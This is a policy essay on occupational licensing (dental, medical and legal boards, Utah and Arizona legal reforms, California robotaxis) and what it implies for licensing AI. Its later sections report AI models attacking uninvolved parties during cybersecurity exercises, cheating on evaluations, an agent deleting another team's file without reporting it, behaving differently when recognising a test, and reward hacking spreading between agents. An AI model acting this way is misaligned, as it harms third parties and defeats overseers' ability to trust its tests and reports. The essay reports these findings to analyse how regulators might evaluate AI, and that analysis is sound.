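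Officials' memories are a weak measure of harm, since a client who gets bad advice may never learn it was bad. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) collects 65 court cases about unauthorized practice, and the harms in such cases include deportation and the loss of a home. The rules do sometimes stop dangerous people, and enforcement seems to have improved since 1979, when only 2 percent of almost 1,200 investigations, inquiries and complaints came from customers and involved a specific injury.

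As in the dental case, judges see little of this enforcement. Officials settle most matters with a warning or a letter, and 88 percent of those who answered reported ten or fewer court proceedings a year. Rhode and Ricca suggest giving enforcement to public prosecutors. New York already does that, and its bar's counsel complained that prosecutors never prioritize these cases unless someone has suffered real harm. That selectiveness could be a reason to give prosecutors the job.

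### Discipline of license holders

In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), which draws on four years of board meetings in Tennessee and more than 180 interviews, Allensworth found that licensing boards tended to be reluctant to expel practitioners. That is hard to explain if boards want only to reduce competition, since every doctor who loses a license is one competitor fewer. Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio that the first hearing concerned a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. The board returned the doctor's license and spent most of the hearing on how to require a chaperone without letting patients know anything was wrong.

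Later, federal agents arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals on opioid charges. Most had no record of discipline. The boards could have suspended their licenses immediately, but they did nothing for meeting after meeting.

Boards respond to this kind of criticism that an arrest is only an accusation and that a trial will soon bring better evidence. They also say that testifying before the board may incriminate the doctor in the criminal case, and that they have few resources to investigate. Finally, they argue that expelling a doctor wastes up to $1.5 million of training and may leave patients in the area without care.

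These are serious reasons, but they don't fully explain what the boards did. An emergency suspension requires no testimony from the doctor. Licensing fees pay for the investigators, and board members like to keep fees low for their colleagues, so the lack of resources is partly their own choice. Boards that worried about access to care when a doctor faced expulsion cared much less about it when deciding whom to admit.

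Allensworth avoids the word "corruption" because board members usually had no connection to the people they judged. They saw someone who had started out much like themselves and deserved another chance. Some also assumed, often correctly, that a disgraced doctor would end up treating other people's families. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from the book, reports that one in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a serious disciplinary record, eight times the rate among all the state's doctors. Employers can look up a doctor's record in the national database of disciplinary actions, but patients can't. Only three boards pay the extra $2 per license holder for automatic alerts from the database.

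Tennessee is only one state, and an observer naturally remembers the worst hearings, so the book is better evidence of how board members think than of how often they make bad decisions. Professional groups also object to judging all licensing by its failures. ARPL, a coalition representing engineers, architects and accountants, told Wisconsin legislators that its professions are highly technical and have uniform standards for education, examinations and experience. ARPL's members include national associations of state licensing boards, so some regulators lobby alongside the people they regulate.

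In Britain, at least half of the people who decide how to regulate doctors are not doctors, and they receive pay and training for the job, Allensworth told the Hoover Institution. The public members of American boards usually get no such training. In Tennessee, state officials regulate cemeteries, while a board of funeral directors regulates funeral directors, and Allensworth considers the cemetery rules simpler and more reasonable. According to Vanderbilt Law School, Allensworth suggests that states consider abolishing the boards and making the decisions themselves. That would be harder for AI, because many of the people who understand the technology best work for the companies that would need the license.

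### Signs of capture

An outsider can look for signs of capture in any licensing regime, whether it covers barbers or AI developers, by checking who drafted the standard, who is exempt from it, who complains and who gets disciplined. These facts are more useful than what board members say about their motives, because people on a captured board may sincerely believe that they are protecting the public.

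Professions often write the first draft of their own licensing law and continue to influence the rules afterwards. At licensing board meetings in Tennessee, representatives of professional associations offered to revise the rules, and busy board members accepted. Experts have to help write technical standards, so their involvement proves little by itself. Requirements that keep rising without new evidence of harm are more worrying. One board required 1,500 hours of supervised practice for drug and alcohol counselors in the 1990s, then 3,000, and eventually 6,000.

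Occupational licensing statutes usually spell out their exemptions for incumbents, but exemptions in a license for companies may be harder to see. A rule that requires a safety team of 50 people formally exempts nobody, but it adds no cost for a company that already has such a team and may be impossible for a company with 20 employees to meet. Detecting this kind of exemption requires comparing what the rule costs an incumbent with what it costs a newcomer.

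Complaints are informative if the regulator records who filed each one and what harm they alleged. Competitors sometimes notice real dangers before customers do, so a regulator shouldn't ignore their complaints. But if most complaints come from competitors and hardly any describe an injury, as with teeth whitening in North Carolina, the regulator is probably protecting license holders from competition.

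Disciplinary records show whether a regulator is as strict with license holders as with outsiders. A low rate of discipline could mean the license holders behave well, so the rate has to be checked against evidence the regulator doesn't control, such as criminal charges, lawsuits and insurance claims. For AI, that evidence would include incident reports from customers and from researchers who don't need a developer's permission to publish.

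## Licenses held by firms, and what they suggest for companies that deploy AI

Most proposals to license AI would license organizations, and a license works differently for a company than for a worker such as a barber. A company can replace its staff or software the day after a regulator approves it. It can also grow to serve a million people under the same license, while a barber cuts one person's hair at a time. Researchers have studied licensed organizations much less than licensed workers, but there is useful evidence on childcare centers, hospitals, law firms and driverless taxis.

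### Childcare centers and hospitals

American states license childcare centers and limit how many children each worker may look after. Many also require a minimum level of education for staff. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) combined business censuses from 1987, 1992 and 1997 with each state's rules to examine how rule changes affected local markets. When a state lowered the limit by one infant per worker, the number of centers fell by roughly a tenth, and poorer areas lost the most.

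Hotz and Xiao measured a child care center's quality by whether a national association of educators had accredited it. Accreditation is voluntary and demands more than state law. Stricter rules raised quality by this measure, mainly in richer areas. A likely reason is that a center with more staff has to charge more, which well-off parents can pay. In a poor area the center may close, and some parents will leave their child with a relative or neighbor whom the rules don't cover.

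Accreditation doesn't measure whether the children did better, and the results for individual rules are uncertain. In a 2005 draft of the study, for example, requiring better-educated staff made accreditation less likely. Still, the overall pattern fits Shapiro's model, in which stricter rules help some buyers and hurt others.

Under a certificate-of-need law, a hospital must convince a state agency that the area needs a new building or service before it may open or expand. New York passed the first such law in 1964. Congress pushed other states to follow in 1974, mainly to control costs. It withdrew that pressure in the 1980s, but most states still have some version of the law. Existing hospitals can usually object to a rival's application.

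The best argument that certificate-of-need laws improve quality is that surgeons and hospitals get better with practice, so it may be safer to concentrate operations in a few places. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) compared outcomes for about 911,000 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery. Hospitals in states with a certificate-of-need law performed 84 percent more of these operations on average, and the odds of death were about 22 percent higher in states without one.

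But states with and without these laws differ in many other ways, and studies of states that repealed them are less favorable to the laws. Ho, Ku-Goto and Jollis (2009), in *Certificate of Need (CON) for Cardiac Care*, found that bypass deaths fell in states that dropped the requirement relative to states that kept it, although the difference didn't last. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, found that after Pennsylvania let its law lapse in 1996, new hospitals entered the market and better surgeons performed a larger share of the operations. The benefit was roughly equal to the cost of setting up the extra programs.

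Regulators grant a certificate of need based on whether the market has room for another hospital, which is a poor guide to the applicant's quality. An AI regulator could end up making the same kind of judgment if it had to decide whether a product was "appropriate" or "necessary", and companies already selling similar products would have an incentive to argue that it was not.

### How Utah and Arizona opened the market for legal services

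The closest parallel to licensing companies that deploy AI comes from law. In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm or give legal advice. Arizona and Utah relaxed these rules in 2020 and began to license companies that the old rules prohibited.

Arizona changed only the rule on ownership. It licenses "alternative business structures", which are firms that have owners who are not lawyers. Lawyers must still do the legal work. According to a policy brief from Stanford Law School (2024), anyone with a controlling interest must pass a background check, and each firm needs an Arizona lawyer as its compliance officer. A committee reviews the application and the state supreme court votes on it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists the fees as $9,000 to apply and $9,000 a year for an ordinary firm, or $3,000 to apply and $2,000 a year for a nonprofit.

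Utah set up a regulatory sandbox, a program that temporarily suspends some rules for approved firms and supervises them. A company could ask to have nonlawyer owners, to let nonlawyers or software provide legal services, or both. Once approved, it had to report who or what provided each service, how long it took, what the client paid and whether the client complained. Utah could suspend a company on good evidence that it was harming clients, even if it had broken no other rule. Utah's approach relied heavily on what happened after a company started work, whereas an ordinary occupational license relies mostly on what applicants did beforehand.

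By June 2022, Utah had received one complaint for every 2,123 services, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site, which cited Stanford's first study of the reforms. There were only 11 complaints in total. Six alleged harm from the service itself, or one per 3,892 services, according to *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (Patrice, 2022). The others concerned matters such as a provider's tone or manner.

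Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) reported later figures for the program in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, a study for IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. By January 2024, companies had provided 76,216 services and the regulator had received 14 complaints, nine of them about harm. That is one harm-related complaint per 8,468 services, less than half the earlier rate.

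The improvement could easily be luck. If complaints arrive at random, six in about 23,350 services are compatible with a true rate between one in 1,800 and one in 10,600, and nine in 76,216 with a rate between one in 4,500 and one in 18,500. Complaints were rare, but these ranges overlap so much that the figures don't show whether the rate fell.

*Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and Knowlton, 2025), Stanford's five-year update, concluded that consumer harm "remains minimal" in both Utah and Arizona. Utah's complaints had reached a total of 20 by April 2025. Arizona regulators had formally disciplined two firms for problems with procedure and oversight.

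Most of this evidence concerns fairly conventional legal work. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about 80 percent of Utah's services. Utah approved only one company to work with little or no involvement from lawyers, and that company withdrew before serving anyone. The complaint rate therefore gives some reassurance about outside owners and nonlawyers who work with lawyers, but none about AI working alone.

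### Why complaints undercount harm

A client has to notice a mistake before complaining about it. Someone who buys a defective will may die before anybody finds the problem, and a tenant who never learns of a good defense will blame the landlord or the judge. Those who do notice must also know which office to contact and think it worth the trouble. If one harmed client in 50 complains, Utah's nine complaints would represent 450 harmed clients, or one per 169 services. The estimated rate of harm depends directly on the fraction who complain, which nobody knows.

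Utah planned to audit the quality of the companies' work, but Cornett and colleagues found that it had completed only three audits by January 2024. All three found the services at least satisfactory, though three audits are too few to draw strong conclusions about 33 companies that had reported data.

Equivalent data on ordinary lawyers would also help, but nobody collects it. Stanford's researchers roughly estimated one complaint per 2,150 services by lawyers, and their 2024 brief described Utah's rate of one harm-related complaint per 7,441 services as much lower. But the estimate for lawyers doesn't seem to be limited to complaints about harm, so the fairer comparison is with Utah's rate for all complaints in 2022, which was almost identical at one per 2,123 services.

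The Arizona Republic interviewed clients and read court records, and found problems that the official data had missed. Its findings appear in LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). More than a dozen licensed firms had been accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. Alabama prosecutors were looking into one firm's connection with an alleged scheme to profit from car accident victims. A Texas woman had accused another firm of making illegal automated calls to her, and the two settled.

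Stanford's count for Arizona used published disciplinary orders, so it would include an accusation only after the State Bar had investigated and acted. The people affected were also often outside Arizona, and a driver in Alabama has little reason to know that the Arizona Supreme Court licensed the firm on the billboard. A system built around client complaints can also easily miss people who never became clients, such as the woman who received the calls.

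Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that nobody had shown that these firms harm clients more often than ordinary law firms do. She is right, and a newspaper that looks for bad cases among more than a hundred firms will usually find some. The investigation shows that the official count was too low, but we can't tell from it whether the reform made clients worse off.

The Republic also found that several members of the committee that advises the court on applications earned money by counseling applicants. They gain when more firms apply, whereas the North Carolina dentists gained from having fewer competitors. Members' financial interests can therefore make a regulator too lenient as well as too strict.

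### What happened to the two programs

Arizona's program grew quickly. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) lists 51 licenses granted in 2024 and none declined, with 114 firms active at the end of the year. All but four of the new licensees were traditional law firms. The program had three staff and a backlog of 79 applications, so it hired an outside investigation company to help. A demanding process can deter weak applicants or make them improve, so a year without refusals doesn't prove that the review was a formality. It does make supervision after approval more important. Yet Chief Justice Ann Timmer told the Republic, "It's unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time."

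By April 2026, Arizona had approved more than 150 applications, according to The Washington Times (2026). At least half of the licensed firms did business in other states, and only a tenth emphasized Arizona in their marketing. Some worked mainly as call centers that passed cases on to other lawyers. In March 2026, Arizona began to require licensees to provide legal services themselves and to devote at least part of their business to Arizonans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). The State Bar had wanted applicants to prove that their license would benefit people in the state. California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted their own lawyers' work with such firms.

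In Utah, by contrast, the number of approved companies fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in April 2025, after the court limited the program to companies that aim to help people who can't get legal services. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* attributes the stricter limits partly to concern about the many investor-owned firms in Arizona that handle personal injury claims. Utah's court also moved the office that runs the program into the State Bar. Christiansen (2023), in a *President's Message* to members, credited the changes to a "positive dialogue" between lawyers and the court.

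That dialogue deserves some suspicion because lawyers compete with these companies. But Utah had other reasons to tighten the rules. A February 2026 interim report, in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026), describes companies from other states that used their approval for marketing and did little for people in Utah. The same report explicitly declines to recommend extensive vetting before approval, and suggests registration and reporting instead for firms with nonlawyer owners. If Utah adopts the idea, it will be a rare case of a government replacing a license with a milder rule.

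Cost was a large part of the problem. The sandbox had two full-time employees for most of its life and a volunteer board that met once a month, with no technology experts to vet applicants. Utah's separate AI office, which runs a pilot of AI prescription renewals, has five staff and supervised only three companies between May 2024 and August 2026. At that ratio, a regulator with 1,000 licensees would need more than 1,600 employees. A larger office would surely be more efficient, but carefully vetting unfamiliar products takes much more work than checking a diploma.

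The sandbox was also meant to attract AI that could provide legal services by itself, but it never did. According to a draft report in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), AI became good enough for complex legal tasks in 2025 and reached consumers directly without any company asking for authorization. Investors had lost interest as the sandbox's rules kept changing. The program is due to end in 2027, and the draft proposes letting legal software operate without a license if it carries prominent disclaimers. A company has little reason to go through months of vetting if it can offer much the same service without a license and expect no penalty.

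### Garfield AI

Companies have a stronger reason to apply in England and Wales, where anyone may give legal advice but only authorized people and firms may carry out certain "reserved" activities, including conducting a case in court. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms, authorized Garfield AI as the first firm to provide regulated legal services mainly through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and when it launched it charged £2 for a reminder letter.

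The regulator gave the firm an ordinary law firm license and added safeguards for this product. The system needs the client's approval before each step. It may not suggest case law, because language models were known to invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other law firm. One founder planned to check every document at first, then only a sample once the system had proved reliable.

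This license limits what can go wrong. The sums are small, the work follows a standard procedure, and a client who is harmed can hold a solicitor responsible and be compensated by an insurer. These limits also make this a fairly easy case. Divorce or immigration work would involve larger losses and fewer standard steps. Checking only a sample of the work would also be riskier, because someone could lose their home through a rare error.

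The outcomes of small claims are a better measure of quality than complaints. Courts record whether a claim succeeds, and a creditor knows whether the money arrived. A regulator could compare the AI's results with those of similar claims filed by solicitors or by the creditors themselves, and so judge the AI's work even if no client complained.

### Robotaxis in California

California's permits for self-driving taxis (robotaxis) show how a license works when the product is AI and the danger is mostly to other people. A company needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

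The DMV grants permission in stages. A company first tests with a trained driver in the car, then applies to test without one, and finally applies for a deployment permit, which lets the public use the service. To test, it must have $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, report collisions within ten days, and report each year how often the automated system disengaged. To test without a driver, it also needs a way to communicate with the car remotely and a plan for dealing with the police. Each stage gives the regulator evidence from real roads before the company can put more people at risk.

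In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars blocked fire engines. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

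The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials video of the impact but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. A law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded that employees tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal safety regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

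Regulators suspended Cruise three weeks after the crash, which was fast compared with how the Tennessee boards acted when they left doctors in practice for months after their arrest. It probably helped that the regulators were not Cruise's colleagues, and that taking its cars off the road left nobody without a ride. Stopping Cruise also made more difference than stopping one bad driver would, because all its cars ran similar software. The company recalled 950 of them to correct the behavior that had caused the dragging.

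However, the permit process did not reveal the fault in advance. Cruise had passed every stage, and testing can easily miss an event as rare as another vehicle throwing a pedestrian under the car. Afterwards, the regulator depended on the company for the evidence, and a duty to report incidents is much weaker if the company decides which part of the video to show.

Waymo kept its permits, and in November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger operating area for it in the Bay Area and Southern California. Tesla, which had no permit for driverless service in California, used human drivers when it began carrying passengers in the Bay Area that year. Since July 2026, state law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours. Police can therefore report violations that the company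 might not have mentioned.

Robotaxis also produce much better safety data than Utah's legal services did, because companies know how many miles the cars have driven and crash reports include people outside the car. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Even that distance is too short to judge deaths, since fewer than one would be expected at the American rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles.

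California's permits can't fully explain Waymo's safety record. Waymo drove many of the miles in Phoenix, where Arizona's rules were lighter, and it had its own reasons to be careful after seeing what happened to Cruise.

### What this predicts for licensing high-risk AI

Malgieri and Pasquale would make high-risk AI unlawful by default, until a firm showed that its system met five requirements, including non-discrimination and appropriateness. Their main argument is that remedies after the fact have failed, because people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a loan or a job often don't find out why and can't afford to sue. In Shavell's model, a safety standard works better than liability under these conditions. The gaps in Utah's complaint data also support the argument, since a regulator that waits for complaints about AI will miss much of the harm.

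Their proposal would probably reduce the number of deployers, especially those that serve poorer customers. A fixed cost of $9,000, for example, comes to $9 per patient for a clinic with 1,000 patients and less than a cent per user for a company with a million. The cost of proving that a system doesn't discriminate could be far higher. If each of 500 clinics had to prove this separately for the same product, they would do most of the same work 500 times. It would be cheaper to test the product once and require each clinic to show only that it uses the product for the approved purpose, on patients like those in the tests.

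The regulator would also need many more experts than Utah or Arizona had. High-risk AI could include systems for hiring, lending, education and medicine, so the regulator might receive thousands of applications. If it were understaffed, it would have to choose between long delays, which favor companies already approved, and quick approvals that mean little. Careful review would be more feasible if licenses were required only for a few uses that could cause serious and irreversible harm, with registration and incident reports required for the rest.

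Some of the five requirements would be easier to apply fairly than others. A regulator can measure accuracy and compare error rates between groups of people. "Appropriate" is a much vaguer standard, and the history of certificate-of-need laws suggests that competitors would use it to argue against newcomers. Defining it narrowly, for example as "tested for the decision the system will make", would make this harder.

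A license will constrain some deployers much more than others. A driverless car on a public street is hard to hide, and a hospital or bank would risk too much by operating without permission. But someone who wants legal or medical advice can ask a general-purpose chatbot instead of a licensed service, as people in Utah did while the sandbox lacked applicants. If licensing makes the approved service slow or expensive, more people will use the unapproved one, and its mistakes won't appear in any licensee's record.

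Regulators would also need to continue some form of approval after deployment, because companies update their software and use it in new settings. California's staged permits are a better model for this than a single examination. Malgieri and Pasquale's burden of proof could be most valuable after deployment. If a company had to keep showing that its system was safe, a regulator could suspend it for withholding evidence, without first proving what the missing part of the video contained.

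## Which findings carry over from workers to AI

Many findings about licensed workers also apply to AI, but often for a different reason. Workers can sell only so many hours a week, they give up their own time for training, and their mistakes mostly affect their own clients. A company with a licensed AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow, and it pays for most of its compliance once. If the model has a flaw, every customer is exposed to it.

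### Fewer sellers, not fewer hours

Licensing workers reduces supply because fewer people enter the occupation, as Kleiner and Soltas found. Licensing AI would not reduce supply in this way. If a regulator approves one tax-advice system and rejects nine, the approved system can serve the customers of all ten, as long as its owner has enough computing power. Buyers would have fewer sellers to choose from, and would worry mainly about high prices rather than long waits. The finding that licensing cuts employment by about a quarter therefore can't be used to estimate how much licensing would reduce the use of AI.

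Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that AI now produces "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost per answer, while professional credentials keep the price of such judgment high. The essay is opinion and has no price data, but its logic also applies to a license for AI. When it costs almost nothing to serve another customer, the price depends mostly on how many sellers compete. Lovén lists regulation that happens to favor large companies as one of the forces concentrating the market, along with the need for capital, data and talent.

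### A cost that companies pay once

Every new barber has to go through barber school, so the total cost of training rises with the number of barbers. An AI developer pays most of its compliance costs once per model, which favors big developers. A standard economic model can be used to calculate the size of that advantage.

Suppose n identical companies sell an AI service, and each decides how much to sell. The markup (the price minus the cost of serving one more customer) is $30 minus $1 for every million units that all the companies sell together. If a company's rivals sell R million units and it sells q million, it earns q(30 − R − q), which is highest when q = (30 − R)/2. Since the companies are identical, each sells 30/(n + 1) million units at a markup of 30/(n + 1) dollars. Before fixed costs, each therefore earns

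900/(n + 1)² million dollars a year.

Companies enter as long as they can cover their fixed costs. If those are $25 million a year, five companies survive, because each earns 900/36, or $25 million, and a sixth would reduce each company's earnings to $18 million. If a license raises the fixed cost to $100 million, only two survive, because each earns 900/9, or $100 million, and a third would reduce each company's earnings to $56 million. The markup doubles and total output falls by a fifth.

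| Rule | Companies | Markup | Units sold | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No license | 5 | $5 | 25 million | $312.5 million |
| License for every company | 2 | $10 | 20 million | $200 million |
| License only above 4 million units | 5, all exempt | $10 | 20 million | $200 million |
| License for every company, and each unit is worth $7.50 more | 2 | $12.50 | 25 million | $312.5 million |

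Buyers lose $112.5 million a year, and the companies don't gain any of it, because they break even with or without the license. Two-thirds of the loss is extra spending on fixed costs, which rise from $125 million for five companies to $200 million for two. The rest is the value of the 5 million units that companies no longer sell. In Kleiner and Soltas's estimates, workers bore most of the loss from licensing, but here buyers bear all of it.

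Exempting small companies can drive the licensed ones out of the market. Suppose companies that sell up to 4 million units a year need no license. A small company can then enter the market alongside the two licensed ones and earn almost $35 million, well above its fixed cost of $25 million. But its sales reduce each licensed company's earnings to $75 million, which no longer covers the license, so they eventually leave. More small companies enter until five of them sell 4 million units each. Buyers pay as much as they would have paid the two licensed companies, and nobody has tested any of the products. Each company could earn more by growing, but not enough to pay for a license.

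A limit of 2 million units wouldn't affect the two licensed companies, because a company selling so few units couldn't cover even its ordinary fixed costs at their prices. The right limit depends on whether small sellers are less dangerous. Small sellers usually are less dangerous if each customer faces a small risk, but not if a single misuse could harm thousands of people.

Exempting incumbents instead would do no harm at first, since the market has no room for a sixth company, but it could keep newcomers out once demand grows. If the $30 in the markup formula rises to $60, the market has room for eleven companies with fixed costs of $25 million each. But if newcomers must pay $100 million, none will enter, and each of the five incumbents earns $75 million a year above its costs. Grandfathering is therefore especially valuable to incumbents in a fast-growing industry like AI.

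The model leaves out any improvement in quality. If the license made each unit worth $7.50 more to buyers, they would be as well off as without it. About $4 would be enough if the companies' profits counted too. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, and preventing that harm could justify a much larger loss to buyers. It treats all the products as identical. The fourfold increase in fixed costs is only an assumption, and a license might add very little to the costs of a company that already spends billions of dollars on training models.

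A costly license would reduce competition, but that would also make the regulator's job easier. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work only where the number of firms is small enough to watch.

### Exams for software

A licensing board usually examines a person once, for a day or two, but a regulator could give a model the same exam thousands of times overnight. Repeating the exam would be useful because a model can behave differently each time.

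In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. If every run carried the same risk, an exam with one run would have missed the problem about four times in five, and an exam with ten runs would have missed it about one time in ten.

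Repeated testing can also detect much rarer failures. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5 percent when N is about 3/p. After 300,000 runs without a failure, a regulator could be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 100,000 cases. A licensing board could not watch an electrician do 300,000 jobs, but a regulator may be able to afford that many runs of a model. The result applies to real use only if the test cases resemble the ones the model will be used for.

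Professional exams may not resemble professional work closely enough to test an AI. A bar exam covers a small part of a lawyer's work, and it is useful because people who can pass it usually have other abilities it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. A model may pass the exam without them. Lovén makes a similar point about institutions in general, which have long relied on good-looking work as a sign of competence. AI makes such work much easier to produce without making it much easier to check.

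A model can also pass by cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5 percent on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. An examiner who looked only at the scores would have overestimated their ability by more than half. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

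Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company gives agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) ordinary work in 25 scenarios and counts the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

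A license for an AI company would reveal little about any particular model, because one company's models can differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, while two newer Google models, which Gray Swan tested within a week of each other, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test cases private so that developers can't train on them, and a licensing exam would need the same protection.

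A regulator would also need to retest models after updates. A dentist's skills seldom change overnight, but a new version of a model can behave worse than the last. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model attacked outsiders during simulated exercises more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. But retesting makes compliance a recurring cost, and requiring a full exam after every small correction would discourage developers from fixing problems. A reasonable compromise would be a short automated test for minor changes and a full exam for new models.

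### Models that recognize the test

Exams are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this at AISI after the July incident. They put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded whether each model tried to attack people uninvolved in the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognized the test.

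Mythos 5 attempted such an attack in 60 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 percent. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognizing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A licensing regulator could have the same dispute with every applicant, and the applicant would know far more about how it trained the model.

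A model can also look worse than it is when it recognizes a test. If its reasoning treats everyone in the exercise as fictional, it may do things it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had wrongly treated real people as simulated in the original incident.

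People also behave better during exams, but their licensing exams mostly test knowledge and skill, which nobody can fake just by noticing that it is an exam. To judge conduct, boards rely on supervised practice, references and discipline. An exam for AI would be just as limited in judging conduct, even if it asked the model how it should behave. Mythos 5 would have done well on a written ethics exam, yet when Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, it often went ahead with an attack in situations where, asked separately, it said the attack would harm real people.

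The study covers only cybersecurity exercises, so models may find a test of tax advice easier or harder to recognize. A regulator could make tests harder to recognize by mixing them into ordinary use, much as companies send mystery shoppers into their stores. It could also examine records of what the model did for real customers. Both would require access to a product in use, which is another reason to continue supervision after approval.

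### Suspending every copy

Suspending an AI model that runs on its developer's computers is far more effective than suspending one bad practitioner, because every copy stops at once. It can also do much more damage, since all the model's users lose the service, while a suspended dentist's patients go to other dentists. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run them.

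Suspending a company's license does more damage when there are fewer competitors. In the fixed-cost example, suspending one of five companies reduces total sales from 25 million to 24 million units and raises the markup from $5 to $6. If licensing has already reduced the market to two companies, suspending one leaves a monopoly, and sales fall from 20 million to 15 million units while the markup rises from $10 to $15. These figures assume that the remaining companies can expand immediately, which is optimistic if customers have built software around the suspended model.

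Tennessee's medical board worried that suspending a doctor could leave patients without care. A regulator would have much more reason to worry about suspending an AI model that thousands of clinics used. If customers have no alternative, the developer knows that the regulator will hesitate, so the threat of suspension is a much weaker deterrent.

Regulators have some milder options for software. They could stop the model from doing the dangerous task while allowing the rest. They could also make the developer go back to the last approved version, if that version doesn't have the same fault. Licensing boards have no equivalent option for a worker such as a dentist. A license could also require large customers to keep a second supplier ready.

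A regulator also has influence over companies that will need its approval again. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to keep the regulator's trust. A licensed barber has less reason to care what the board thinks. AI developers replace their models often, so they should behave more like drug companies in this respect, if the regulator is able and willing to refuse the next model.

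### The same flaw in every copy

Doctors make different mistakes from one another, and one doctor's bad habit affects a few thousand patients at most. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a single flaw can harm many more people. The average harm need not be higher, but more of it comes from large incidents.

Suppose five companies share a market equally, and each company's model has a 2 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average, 2 percent of customers have a flawed model. The probability that at least half of them do is only about 1 in 13,000, because three models would have to be flawed at once. Now suppose a license halves the risk for each model but leaves only two companies. The average falls to 1 percent, but the probability that at least half of customers are affected rises to about 1 in 50. The license is still an improvement if each person's harm is separate, but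 it may not be if the harm grows faster than the number of victims, as it would if half the country's hospitals had to stop using the same system on the same day.

This calculation assumes that the flaws are independent, which is unlikely for models with similar training data. Bad behavior can also spread between agents that work together. In experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These results show that testing one agent alone may not predict what a group will do. They are not evidence about separate copies serving separate customers, because the agents could see each other's work.

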